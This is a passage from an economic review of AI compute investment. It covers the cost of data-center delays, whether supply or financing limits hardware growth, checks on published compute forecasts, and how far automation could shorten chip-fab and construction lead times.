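if $\Delta v$, the value of one more completed plant, exceeds $\rho$, and zero otherwise. With $\beta = 2$, this is $\lambda^* = \Delta v - \rho$. It closely resembles the rule from q theory, in which investment is proportional to $q - 1$, except that money now buys a better chance of finishing soon instead of a certain amount of capital.

The random rule produces a range of outcomes, which helps with forecasts, but it makes very early completion too likely. A project with an average wait of two years has a 22 percent chance of finishing in its first six months. Requiring four random stages in sequence, each averaging six months, keeps the two-year average and reduces that chance to 2 percent. This change would also combine the random rule with time to build.

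In Crosier and colleagues' simulations, the investor eventually stops building even though demand from data centers keeps growing, because each new plant lowers the price all existing plants receive. This result depends on a single investor owning the entire supply, because a new competitor would not care about the older plants' profits. The simulations also end after six years and give the plants no value beyond that date, so investment falls toward the end. Real owners of long-lived plants do not face this cutoff.

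### What a month of delay costs

Newkirk and colleagues and the Carnegie model put very different values on time, even though the sites they describe earn similar revenue.

| | Newkirk and colleagues | Carnegie model |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 100,000 H100s, 131 megawatts | Blackwell chips, 100 megawatts |
| Monthly revenue or rental value | $175 million | Nearly $200 million |
| Treatment of a delay | Revenue is lost | Revenue arrives later |
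| Cost per month of delay | $175 million | $46–59 million |
| Cost per month for each megawatt | $1.3 million | $0.5–0.6 million |

Newkirk and colleagues multiply the idle chips by a rental price of $2.40 an hour and count the full amount as a loss. In the Carnegie model, the delayed site still earns its revenue, but later, and future money is worth about 6 percent less for each year of delay. A one-year delay costs $550 million, or $46 million a month, while a three-month delay costs $178 million, or $59 million a month. The monthly figures differ partly because the model discounts cash by whole years.

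Whether to count rent as lost during a delay depends on whether the owner has already bought the chips. A chip sitting in a warehouse loses some of its most valuable months while newer models come out, so counting the rent as lost is fairly accurate. But chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so an owner who learns of a delay early enough can postpone the purchase and perhaps get a better chip for the same money. Newkirk and colleagues don't account for that. Neither estimate includes what an AI developer loses if a competitor gets ahead during the delay, which could be worth more than the rent.

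### How far money can buy out the delay

Newkirk and colleagues compare grid power with gas plants and with solar panels and batteries that supply a data center directly. They conclude that a solar system that distributes direct current is cheapest in 85 percent of American locations once the cost of delay is included. If developers can build gas plants in three years instead of about four, solar is cheapest in 55 percent of locations and gas in 35 percent.

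In their West Texas example, whether solar is worthwhile depends heavily on the value of time. Solar power there costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the 5.5 cents they use for grid power in Houston. They value a saving of 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at $570 million over the life of the project, so an extra 21.5 cents costs about $2 billion. If each month saved is worth $175 million, solar has to open the site 11 months sooner to justify that extra cost. At the Carnegie model's monthly cost, adjusted for the size of the site, it has to save 26 to 33 months.

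Solar would probably not save that much time. Newkirk and colleagues allow 24 months to build it and assume three years for a grid connection in Texas. They took the grid times from the queue for power plants and acknowledge that large users' requests may follow a different pattern. If a grid-powered site takes 30 months, as Carnegie estimates, solar saves only six months, which is too little under either value of time. Newkirk and colleagues' grid price leaves out upgrades a new site may need, but these would not close the cost gap. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts power connections at about $400 million for a 200-megawatt campus, which scales to roughly $260 million for a site this size.

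The national result is just as sensitive. At the median location, solar and grid power cost the same when an hour of chip time is worth $1.61. In the Carnegie model, a delay costs 23 to 30 percent of revenue, or $0.55–0.71 an hour. At those values, the grid would be cheaper in well over half of the locations. The claim that speed outweighs the price of electricity is therefore much weaker for solar systems that a site has to pay for over decades.

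Temporary gas power is a better bargain. In the Carnegie estimates, on-site generation opens a site 12 months sooner. Doubling the price of turbines reduces the value of a 100-megawatt site by $168 million, so the turbines cost about that much, or about twice that if the figure is an average that includes sites without turbines. At the Colorado gas price that Newkirk and colleagues use, burning gas costs about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which adds around $30 million over a year compared with Texas grid power. The total is $200–370 million before maintenance and backup equipment, well below the $550 million that a year's delay costs.

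This works only for buyers who can get the equipment soon. A large turbine ordered today would take two to three years to arrive, which might be longer than the 30 months a grid connection takes. Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells can arrive earlier, but they are harder to use at gigawatt scale, and their makers also have limited capacity. Until manufacturers expand production, a higher bid only changes which developer gets the turbine.

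The cheapest way to get a data center connected sooner may be to use less grid power on a few days a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if the sites reduced their grid demand 1 percent of the time. Shutting down 100,000 H100s for 1 percent of the year would forgo about $21 million of rent, less than half the cost of one month's delay even in the Carnegie model. Batteries could avoid some of that loss. The developer gains time only if the utility agrees to connect the site earlier in return.

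## Do physical or financial limits stop investment first in simulations?

Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 units of AI hardware in the first year at a price of 1 each, and expand their capacity by 50 percent a year. Buyers have 80 to spend, and their funds grow by 80 percent a year.

| Year | Suppliers can deliver | Buyers can spend | Hardware bought | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
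| 2 | 150 | 144 | 144 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 225 | 259 | 225 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 338 | 467 | 338 | 1.38 |

Money limits investment for the first two years, then supply does. In the third year, buyers have 259 to spend but only 225 units are available, so the extra money raises the price by 15 percent without adding hardware.

### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a limit is the gain from loosening it slightly. In the first year, one more dollar buys one more unit of hardware, while one more unit of capacity would stand idle. In the third year, one more dollar only raises the price, while one more unit of capacity means one more unit installed. If a unit is worth $v$ to its user and costs 1 to make, the shadow prices of money and supply satisfy

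$$\lambda_M + \lambda_S = v - 1$$

and the limit that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero. With $v = 1.5$, loosening the binding limit by one unit gains 0.5. If $v$ falls to 1, both shadow prices are zero, because buyers already have all the hardware they want. Investment can therefore stop for lack of demand, with money and factories to spare.

The binding constraint switches because funds and capacity grow at different speeds. Funds catch up with capacity after

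$$\frac{\ln(100/80)}{\ln(1.8/1.5)} \approx 1.2\ \text{years}$$

and the switch can reverse just as quickly. If funds grow by only 20 percent in the fourth year, buyers have 311 to spend. At a price of 1, suppliers are left with 26 units of idle capacity that they started building when money was plentiful.

In the third year, a firm that raises more money gets more hardware only by outbidding another firm. The fact that a start-up cannot afford chips is therefore weak evidence that money limits investment across the industry.

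Real suppliers can usually deliver a little more at a higher price, which makes the switch gradual. If supply rises by $\varepsilon$ percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the hardware bought is

$$\ln N = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\ln M + \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\ln S$$

where $M$ is money and $S$ is what suppliers would deliver at the ordinary price. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value that GATE's cost formula gives when gross growth is 100 percent, 1 percent more money buys only 0.33 percent more hardware. With an elasticity of 15, the middle of House and Shapiro's range, it buys 0.94 percent more. A modeller who picks the elasticity has thus largely decided in advance whether money or capacity matters more.

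### Davidson's investment rules

Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Spending in the model grows slowly until governments and large companies "wake up" to AI's potential to add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. The simulation places that moment at about 6 percent automation. After it, the computing power behind the largest training run has four sources of growth:

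| Source | Growth rate after the wake-up |
|---|---|
| Number of chips produced | 22% |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | 75%, until it nears a ceiling |
| Computing power per dollar | About 25% at first, rising over many years toward 88% |
| Efficiency of software | 31% |

These rates are continuous, so 22 percent means about 25 percent more chips each year. Davidson based that figure mainly on TSMC's revenue growth, munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a fab, and thought anything from 10 to 40 percent was possible. The report describes such numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

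Money rarely limits investment in this model. Davidson assumed that after the wake-up, buyers would pay for all the chips anyone could make, and he ignored the resulting rise in prices. The model caps spending at 10 percent of world output, but AI usually reaches full automation before spending reaches that cap. Davidson has acknowledged that the model leaves out firms' profit incentives, and that progress would be slower if AI companies could not capture enough of the value they create to raise the money.

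The forecast of 22 percent growth was a good guess for chipmaking capacity, but a poor guide to AI hardware. TSMC's total wafer output grew 30 percent in the year to early 2026, or 26 percent as a continuous rate. Davidson wrote that a buyer who wanted $100 billion of AI chips at once "simply couldn't" get them, since Nvidia's data center revenue was about $10 billion. In 2024, however, five American companies spent $107 billion on AI servers. Chipmakers had shifted existing capacity to AI much faster than they could build new capacity. The model could not show this shift because, as Davidson noted, it does not separate AI computing from other computing.

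The published tests provide more information about automation than about chips. Without AI's contribution to research and production, the time from 20 to 100 percent automation rises from 5 to 14 years in the medium scenario and from 3.7 to 16.5 years in the short scenario. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median time of 3.6 years across many random draws of the parameters.

A simple calculation with the rates in the table isolates the effect of chip production. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute as 20 percent automation. The calculation leaves out AI's own contribution, keeps computing power per dollar growing at 25 percent, and assumes the largest training run's share of the world's chips grows tenfold and then stays constant. Covering the gap then takes 8.9 years. It takes 10.5 years if chip production grows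 at 10 percent, and 7.2 if it grows at 40 percent. The size of the gap matters far more. A tenfold gap takes 1.5 years and a 100-million-fold gap takes about 21, and Davidson would not have been surprised by a gap of either size. When the full simulation also leaves out AI's own contribution, its medium scenario takes 14 years. This is longer than in the simple calculation, partly because faster chip production takes time to increase the total stock of chips.

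### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean (2025), in the AI 2027 *Compute Forecast*, made a more detailed estimate of supply for a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In the forecast, the world's AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips account for a factor of 1.35 and greater production for a factor of 1.65. Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production. Makers of both would double their raw capacity each year, but output would grow only about 1.65-fold because newer designs are harder to make. A shortage of wafers would slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year, but only after 2027.

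| | Forecast | Outcome or later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | More than 15 million |
| Yearly growth of the stock | 2.25-fold | About 2.3-fold |
| AI data center power at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| Spending in 2025 | $400 billion | About $410 billion |
| Spending in 2026 | $600 billion | About $810 billion |

The outcomes come from figures given earlier. The stock and its growth are Epoch AI's estimates, and the power figure is the starting point of the Europe 2031 forecast. The spending figure covers everything the five largest companies buy, including warehouses and ordinary servers, but leaves out smaller builders and Chinese companies.

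The hardware forecast has been largely accurate, but the power forecast was too low by half. Dean was right about memory but underestimated the risk of a wafer shortage, since TSMC was already short of 3-nanometer capacity in 2026.

The biggest surprise is spending, which the forecast had growing 1.5-fold in 2026. It is on course to nearly double, a growth factor about 31 percent higher than expected. Sales of computing power were forecast to grow 2.3-fold and have been growing 2.5-fold, a factor only about 10 percent higher. If both comparisons are sound, most of the extra money did not buy extra computing power that year, much as in the third year of the two-limit example. But some of it went on buildings and power equipment for sites that will open later, so the comparison overstates how much went into higher prices.

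Dean calculated spending by multiplying the amount of hardware that factories could make by its expected cost, without checking whether buyers could raise the money. In the forecast, the leading AI company's revenue grows about threefold a year, so there is assumed to be enough demand to justify the construction.

### What slower compute would do to AI capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a compute slowdown would affect AI capability, which they measure by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organization METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 50 percent reliability succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

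In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. A slowdown therefore hurts twice. If the time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, as the past data suggest, then

$$\frac{d \ln Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d \ln R}{dt}$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon, $R$ is total research and training compute and $c$ is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

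Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away arrives after 5 years instead of 3.5. One nine doublings away takes 8.5 years instead of 5.25, so its delay is more than twice as long.

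The evidence for the power law is decent but narrow. Across different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, a single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91 percent of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95 percent after correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The largest models fell a little below the line.

A bigger doubt is whether better algorithms depend only on compute. If they also depend on researchers, and the number of researchers keeps growing, a compute slowdown would slow algorithmic progress less. If AI systems could quickly improve their own software without more hardware, algorithmic progress would no longer depend on compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. Chip sales had also shown no slowdown by November 2026.

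These delays look the same whether investors refuse to pay or factories cannot deliver. But Whitfill and colleagues convert dollars into computing power by assuming that hardware keeps getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate, so their forecast would not account for a shortage that raised prices. If prices rose by 15 percent, the same budget would buy 13 percent less hardware.

### Which models could rank the limits?

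Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) projects total AI spending by starting from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's revenue and adding spending on the data centers and power that the chips would need. In its baseline, AI investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

| Model | Money | Supply | What stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Unlimited up to 10% of world output | Fixed growth in chip production | Chip production |
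| Dean | Unlimited | Growth limits for each component | Packaging and memory |
| Europe 2031 | Unlimited | Limited number of EUV machines | EUV machines |
| GATE | Anything the planner can take from world output | Steeply rising cost | The cost of speed |
| Wachter and Wachter, before 2029 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Firms' desired stock |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's spending plan | Unlimited at trend prices | The spending plan |
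| Lee and Greenbaum | Enough for analysts' sales forecasts | Enough for the same forecasts | The sales forecasts |

None of these models can show which limit stops investment first, because assuming unlimited money leaves only supply to stop growth, and assuming unlimited supply leaves only money or demand. GATE comes closest to including both limits, because its planner gives up consumption to pay for hardware. But the planner can commit a fifth of world output at once, which no company's lenders would allow.

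A useful test would need limited supply, limited funds and a link from hardware already installed to next year's funds. The simplest link is the payback period $T$, the number of years a data center takes to earn back its cost. If owners reinvest everything they earn and raise nothing from outside, the gross growth rate of their stock is

$$\frac{N}{K} = \frac{1}{T}$$

If AI hardware pays for itself in one year, its earnings can finance gross growth of 100 percent a year, but if it takes three years, they can finance only 33 percent. Faster growth requires profits from other businesses or money from investors. Wachter and Wachter's figures imply gross growth of about 84 percent in 2026, so AI hardware would have to pay for itself in about 14 months to finance its own expansion.

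### Signs of each limit

Market data could show whether physical or financial limits stop investment first, but some popular indicators can't distinguish between the two. High rental prices for computing power, for example, show that users want more of it than exists, which would be true whether builders lacked chips or funds.

| Sign | Supply binds | Money binds | Demand binds |
|---|---|---|---|
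| Rental prices | High | High | Falling |
| Chipmakers' profit margins | High or rising | Under pressure | Under pressure |
| Order backlogs | Long | Shrinking | Shrinking |
| Idle chips | In storage, if power is short | Few | Many, for lack of customers |
| Credit spreads | Narrow | Wide | Wide |
| Cancelled projects | For lack of power or parts | For lack of funding | For lack of tenants |

A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a safe government borrower. It widens when lenders fear losses, even if builders have other sources of money, so a wide spread doesn't prove that financing is limiting investment. Heavy borrowing is also ambiguous, because it shows that firms need outside funds but also that lenders are still providing them.

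Backlogs and margins are also imperfect measures of a shortage. Buyers who expect a shortage may order more than they need, which inflates the backlog. Lee and Greenbaum say that customers in parts of the AI supply chain "buy out the store before the storm". Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 75 percent on its data center chips, but a company with few rivals can keep its margin high without any shortage.

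That margin also protects hardware production from a shortage of money. Three Bank of Italy economists, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a server rack with 72 Nvidia chips costs $3 million and that the complete data center costs $4.5 million per rack, including the rack itself. If Nvidia's margin applied to the whole rack, making it would cost about $750,000. If buyers' budgets then fell by 20 percent, Nvidia could sell the same number of racks by cutting the price to $2.1 million, which is still well above that cost, though it might prefer to sell fewer at a higher price. A moderate funding squeeze could therefore reduce chipmakers' profits before it slowed the growth of the compute stock.

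### Do data centers pay for themselves in a year?

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a payback period of about one year for a $4.5 million rack. In October 2025, cloud companies' list prices for renting such a rack ranged from $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running it costs about $190,000 a year. A fully rented rack would repay its purchase price in about eight months at the lowest list price and in less than six at the highest. The one-year estimate leaves limited room for idle time and discounts, because owners have to collect about 71 percent of the lowest list price to break even in a year.

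The economists list several costs that they could not measure, including overheads, broken chips, rental management software and discounts on long contracts. Charges for storage and networking would add revenue. They doubt that any of this would change the result radically.

Contract discounts could change the payback time a lot, though. In the Carnegie model described earlier, a 100-megawatt site with Blackwell chips, the same generation as in these racks, earns nearly $200 million a month. At Patel's figure of about $50 billion per gigawatt, the site costs about $5 billion. If running costs are in the same proportion as in the Bank of Italy estimate, the payback time is about 2.3 years. At the $2.35 an hour that SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year H100 contracts, a $30,000 chip, plus $15,000 for the rest of the data center, takes about 2.4 years to pay for itself.

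Cloud companies' revenue also suggests that investment takes longer than a year to pay back. Carpinelli and colleagues report that the three largest public clouds took in about $350 billion over four quarters and were growing at well above 20 percent a year. Growth of 25 percent would mean about $70 billion more revenue than in the previous four quarters. Large technology companies had invested $245 billion in 2024, and a one-year payback would have required about that much extra revenue. The comparison is imperfect because Meta and others use their hardware themselves, some of the money bought ordinary cloud equipment, and new sites take time to open. But even if only half of the $245 billion served cloud customers, the extra revenue was too small for a one-year payback.

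Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, a dollar of hardware has to earn 40 cents a year, so investors need a payback of 2.5 years or less. A one-year payback would give a marginal q of 2.5 and a very strong reason to build faster, but at 2.3 years q is only about 1.1. The true break-even period is probably nearer three years, because buildings outlast chips, but investors would still have much less room for disappointment than they would at list prices.

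Rents will also fall if supply catches up with demand. Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledge that margins depend on scarcity and could shrink significantly if capacity exceeds demand. A short payback period in 2025 is good evidence of a shortage that year, but we can't infer from it that the same site will earn as much in 2028.

### Which limit binds in 2026?

For the largest companies, most evidence from 2026 suggests that supply limits investment before financing does. Lee and Greenbaum find that rental prices for even the older A100 and H100 chips suggest useful lives of five to six years or more, though they note that an extreme shortage may explain those prices. ASML's full order book and Microsoft's late deliveries are also consistent with a supply limit, and the four largest companies kept raising their spending as their cash declined.

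The shortage is partly a lack of power. The gap between forecast chip production and operating data centers may mean that chips are going unused because there aren't enough data centers to house them. If so, neither more chips nor more money for them would increase operating compute.

A financial limit is more plausible for other companies and in later years. Oracle already needs outside funds and customer prepayments. For the five largest spenders together, a payback of 2.3 years would let hardware worth about $900 billion at the start of 2026 earn back roughly $390 billion during the year. Wachter and Wachter forecast spending of $755 billion, so about $360 billion would have to come from other sources. With a one-year payback, the hardware would earn back enough to cover all of the forecast spending. Profits from advertising, software and retail can cover much of the gap in 2026, but they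 are growing far more slowly than AI investment.

Physical delays can also cause a financial limit, as Lee and Greenbaum describe. Companies commit money on schedule, but sites open late, so revenue arrives late too. If enough projects stall at once, investors start to doubt demand and postpone or shrink their plans. In the data, financing would then fail first, even though the original cause was a shortage of transformers or electricians. In May 2026 they thought the industry was closer to ordinary delay than to this outcome, "though the buffer is not wide".

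Forecasts of spending and supply imply a switch from physical to financial limits. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, spending grows by only about 16 percent a year from 2026 to 2031, while TSMC's wafer output and ASML's planned capacity have been growing at about 30 percent. If AI hardware production grew by 30 percent a year at 2026 prices, buyers would need to spend about $2.8 trillion in 2031, but they spend $1.6 trillion in the baseline. Either suppliers would expand less, prices would fall by more than 40 percent, or buyers would spend more than analysts expected. Buyers have exceeded expectations so far, with the five largest companies raising their 2026 spending plans by about $55 billion between June and October alone.

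## Can AI shorten the lead times that limit it?

GATE's cost formula stays the same even as AI takes over all human work, though very capable AI might build fabs much faster or bypass today's chip supply chain with something like nanotechnology. In a review that Epoch AI published, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the model's apparent assumptions on such questions "fatal" and thought they amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. He did credit GATE with improving on earlier models' account of how AI's earnings pay for new fabs. But the steep cost formula still applies to that spending, so apart from better chips, automation mostly raises the budget and does little to change how much hardware a given budget buys.

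### How fast could factories copy themselves?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with existing technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse reason from the return on a robot that a doubling time of months is possible. They call this a soft lower bound on growth because outside investors would add money to what the robots earn.

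Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives an example of such a return: a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Robots can't double every six weeks, though, because they also need factories, metal and electricity. Binder therefore calculates how fast the whole system could grow, using US government tables that record what every industry buys from every other. In this calculation, the system doubles about once a year if machines do all the work and owners reinvest all the output.

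Construction delays slow this growth only a little. In the longer version of the calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, output doubles every 10.5 months with no delays and plants running around the clock. The doubling time rises to 11 months if structures take six months to build, and to 14 months if they take two years. Binder counts only half the building time as delay, because builders spend the money gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish typical structures in three to six months. Consumption slows growth more than these delays do. With moderate delays, costlier mining and energy, and people consuming part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years.

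Delays matter more when production is more efficient. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with an economy that makes only one kind of capital. If a year's output could build $a$ copies of the existing capital, and new capital takes $L$ years to start working, the growth rate $g$ satisfies

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

because today's new capital comes from the output of $L$ years ago, when the economy was smaller. Ignoring depreciation, the doubling times in months are:

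| Delay | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ | $a = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 11.8 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 year | 14.7 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| 2 years | 19.5 | 13.8 | 10.4 |

If capital becomes four times as productive, it doubles four times as fast without a delay but less than twice as fast with a two-year delay.

A compute model can't simply borrow Binder's growth rate, which describes the whole economy. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that leading-edge chips, the kind AI developers need most, could be the bottleneck. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. But Binder had not studied the question in detail and accepted that the tables might not show a chip shortage within a larger sector.

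### A lead time that falls with automation

Suppose a project takes 24 months, and AI does half of it ten times faster but cannot speed up the rest. The faster half then takes 1.2 months and the other half still takes 12, so the project takes about 13 months. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below 12 months.

A model can make the lead time depend on automation in the same way:

$$L(f) = L_0\left[1 - s f\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

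$L_0$ is today's lead time, $s$ is the share of it that AI could ever speed up, $f$ is the fraction of that work AI already does, and $k$ is how many times faster AI works. In the example, $s$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 10. When $f$ is 0.4, the project takes just under 20 months.

It is better to track office work and physical work separately, because a model with a single value of $f$ for the whole economy would wrongly speed up concrete pours when AI automated accounting. Suppose a 24-month project consists of 6 months of design and planning, 12 months of construction and 6 months of unavoidable waiting. AI that made design and planning ten times faster would shorten the project to 18.6 months. If robots also doubled the speed of construction, the project would take 12.6 months.

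The cost of building faster can fall in the same way. If GATE's timescale $a$ fell in proportion to the lead time in the first example, from 2 years to 1.1, the next chip at 100 percent gross growth would cost about 9 times its ordinary price instead of 27 times. The budget that buys 100 percent growth at the original timescale would then buy 145 percent.

Falling lead times could also offset the delays that come with larger projects. Under Epoch AI's rule of one extra year for every tenfold increase in scale, planned growth of 3.4-fold a year became 2.2-fold. If AI also takes $h$ years off the lead time each year, completed compute grows by

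$$\frac{g}{1+g-h}$$

powers of ten a year, where $g$ is planned growth in the same unit. Taking off three months each year raises growth from 2.2-fold to 2.6-fold. But at that pace, cutting a lead time from 24 months to 13 takes less than four years, and then growth falls back to 2.2-fold. When developers' plans set the pace, a shorter lead time brings hardware forward once. It raises growth permanently only if the new hardware helps to build the next round, as in Binder's economy.

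### Which steps resist?

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, considers AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer expects such AI to greatly speed up plant design, construction planning, defect analysis and technician training.

Process tuning is harder to speed up. A new production line makes many faulty chips at first, so engineers run wafers through thousands of steps, find the faults, adjust the machines and try again. This has historically taken one to two years at the leading edge. AI can analyze each batch faster, but an advanced wafer takes about three months to make, so six rounds of trials, each depending on the last, would take 18 months even if the analysis took no time. Better simulation could reduce the number of rounds, but the engineer doubts it could replace them,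 because defects often come from interactions that nobody knew to model.

Tool deliveries depend on other companies' factories. The engineer estimates that assembling an EUV machine and setting it up in a fab takes seven to nine months. For some equipment, most of the wait is time in a queue. Binder estimates that a large transformer takes three months to make, although North American buyers wait more than two years on average. AI could shorten that queue by helping transformer makers expand, but better scheduling at the data center would not.

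Physical construction has limits too, since concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength and tools can't go in before the building is ready. However, robots could work nights, and builders could make more parts off site. AI can prepare a permit application, but an official still has to approve it. Binder's fastest scenario removes all regulatory time, so it depends on assumptions about governments as well as technology.

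### What has AI sped up so far?

The largest reported gains are in the grid studies that new power plants wait for. In *Commissioner Rosner's Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation*, a US energy regulator reports that one program took 10 days to produce results largely similar to those of a study that had taken nearly two years. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, cut an early phase of its studies from months to days with a program called SUGAR. Westphal reports in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* that SUGAR found more than 99 percent of the grid constraints that MISO's existing software had identified. SUGAR simulates power flows, so its results are evidence for automation in general more than for the AI systems in growth models.

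Faster calculations have not yet removed the delays. MISO had no plans to use SUGAR in the two later phases, according to answers published by ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) found that automation was beginning to help across several regions but that delays and repeat studies persisted at MISO. Electrical equipment, grid construction and local permits had become about as limiting as the studies.

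*Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (PJM, 2026) reports that the main studies in the three phases of PJM's interconnection process took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days. Cutting the first to 10 days would shorten the total by 110 days, or 24 percent, but that is only about 6 percent of the median 4.8-year wait for power plants that opened in early 2026. Data centers do not wait in this queue, so they would gain only indirectly.

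The effects of new rules and extra staff can be mistaken for gains from software. S&P Global (2026) reports that PJM's active queue had fallen from 424 gigawatts to 31 by June 2026. But PJM was moving to new rules, and Campbell and colleagues count 220 gigawatts of applications for the first round under those rules. PJM also kept its studies on schedule by both hiring more people and using new software.

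Reported savings in fab construction are weeks or months. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* describes a North American project that used AI to test and revise its building schedule, saving two months (10 percent of the timeline) and 12 percent of the cost. With $s$ at 0.5 and $k$ at 10, the lead time formula gives a 10 percent saving when AI does about 22 percent of the work it could do. Buildots' *Intel Case Study* estimates that its progress-tracking software saves Intel about four weeks per fab, or 3 percent of the 30 months that American fabs averaged in the 2010s. McKinsey is a consultancy and Buildots sells the software, so both have reason to report their successes.

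TSMC is also reportedly speeding up construction in Arizona, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* questions whether toolmakers can deliver in time. Experience and money could explain the faster building without any help from AI. The same is true of data centers that open early because their owners paid for on-site power.

AI raises output at working fabs but does not shorten the construction of new ones. GlobalFoundries reduced scrap by 20 percent in Singapore with an AI inspection system, according to IndustryWeek's *How GlobalFoundries Tames AI For Real Gains*. For a fab that scraps 5 percent of its wafers, a reduction of that size adds only about 1 percent to output. McKinsey puts typical gains in equipment throughput at 3 to 5 percent, which an industry expanding 30 percent a year adds in six to ten weeks. Bahadur and da Silva cite case studies that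 report double-digit improvements in throughput and production time from AI agents that adjust schedules as conditions change.

The largest reported speedup is in technology development. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, a supplier reports that GPUs run simulations of transistors and manufacturing steps 20 to 100 times faster. Much of that gain comes from faster hardware, and chips designed with these tools still have to be manufactured. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better chip technology takes many months to reach users and new fabs take years, compared with about three months to train a new AI model.

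### Do the limits give way soon?

Lead times could shorten quickly if AI did the work of scarce skilled workers and high profits pushed firms to remove the remaining limits. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, identifies a shortage of such workers as a limit on chip manufacturing. Forethought estimates a roughly 80 percent chance that automated chip production could sustain accelerating growth by itself, setting aside regulation and conflict. It reasons that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and that any improvement in their design adds to that.

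Construction lead times are most likely to keep limiting AI if robots lag far behind software. In an illustrative calculation, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) has AI automating cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. This gap results from the model's assumptions about how much computing power physical work needs. Binder expects almost no gap, because AI that can do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, should also be able to control a robot.

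The Samsung engineer thinks even capable humanoid robots would change little, since leading fabs already automate nearly everything except repairs. Office-work AI and robots together would raise the growth of advanced chip production from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent over the next two to three years. The engineer calls this "ultimately a guess", and the starting rate looks low beside TSMC's recent 30 percent growth in wafer output. Applying the same proportional gain to 30 percent gives:

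| Assumption | Yearly growth in chip capacity | Capacity after five years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not speed up expansion | 30% | 371 |
| The engineer's proportional gain | 36–39% | 465–519 |
| Capacity doubles every year from the start | 100% | 3,200 |

Binder's argument doesn't support the last row for the first few years. Today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly, so Binder expects overall production to take several years to double even if suitable AI arrived immediately. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, growing 19 percent a year, and another two to double again. Data centers could grow faster than that by taking power from other users, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

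The engineer and Binder therefore disagree less about the next three years than about the decade after. Forethought's gradual scenario also starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and later reaches doubling times of months or less. In a simulation, fixed lead times may be a tolerable approximation for the first few years after AI learns to do most office work, but fixing them for decades would rule out the industrial explosion by assumption.
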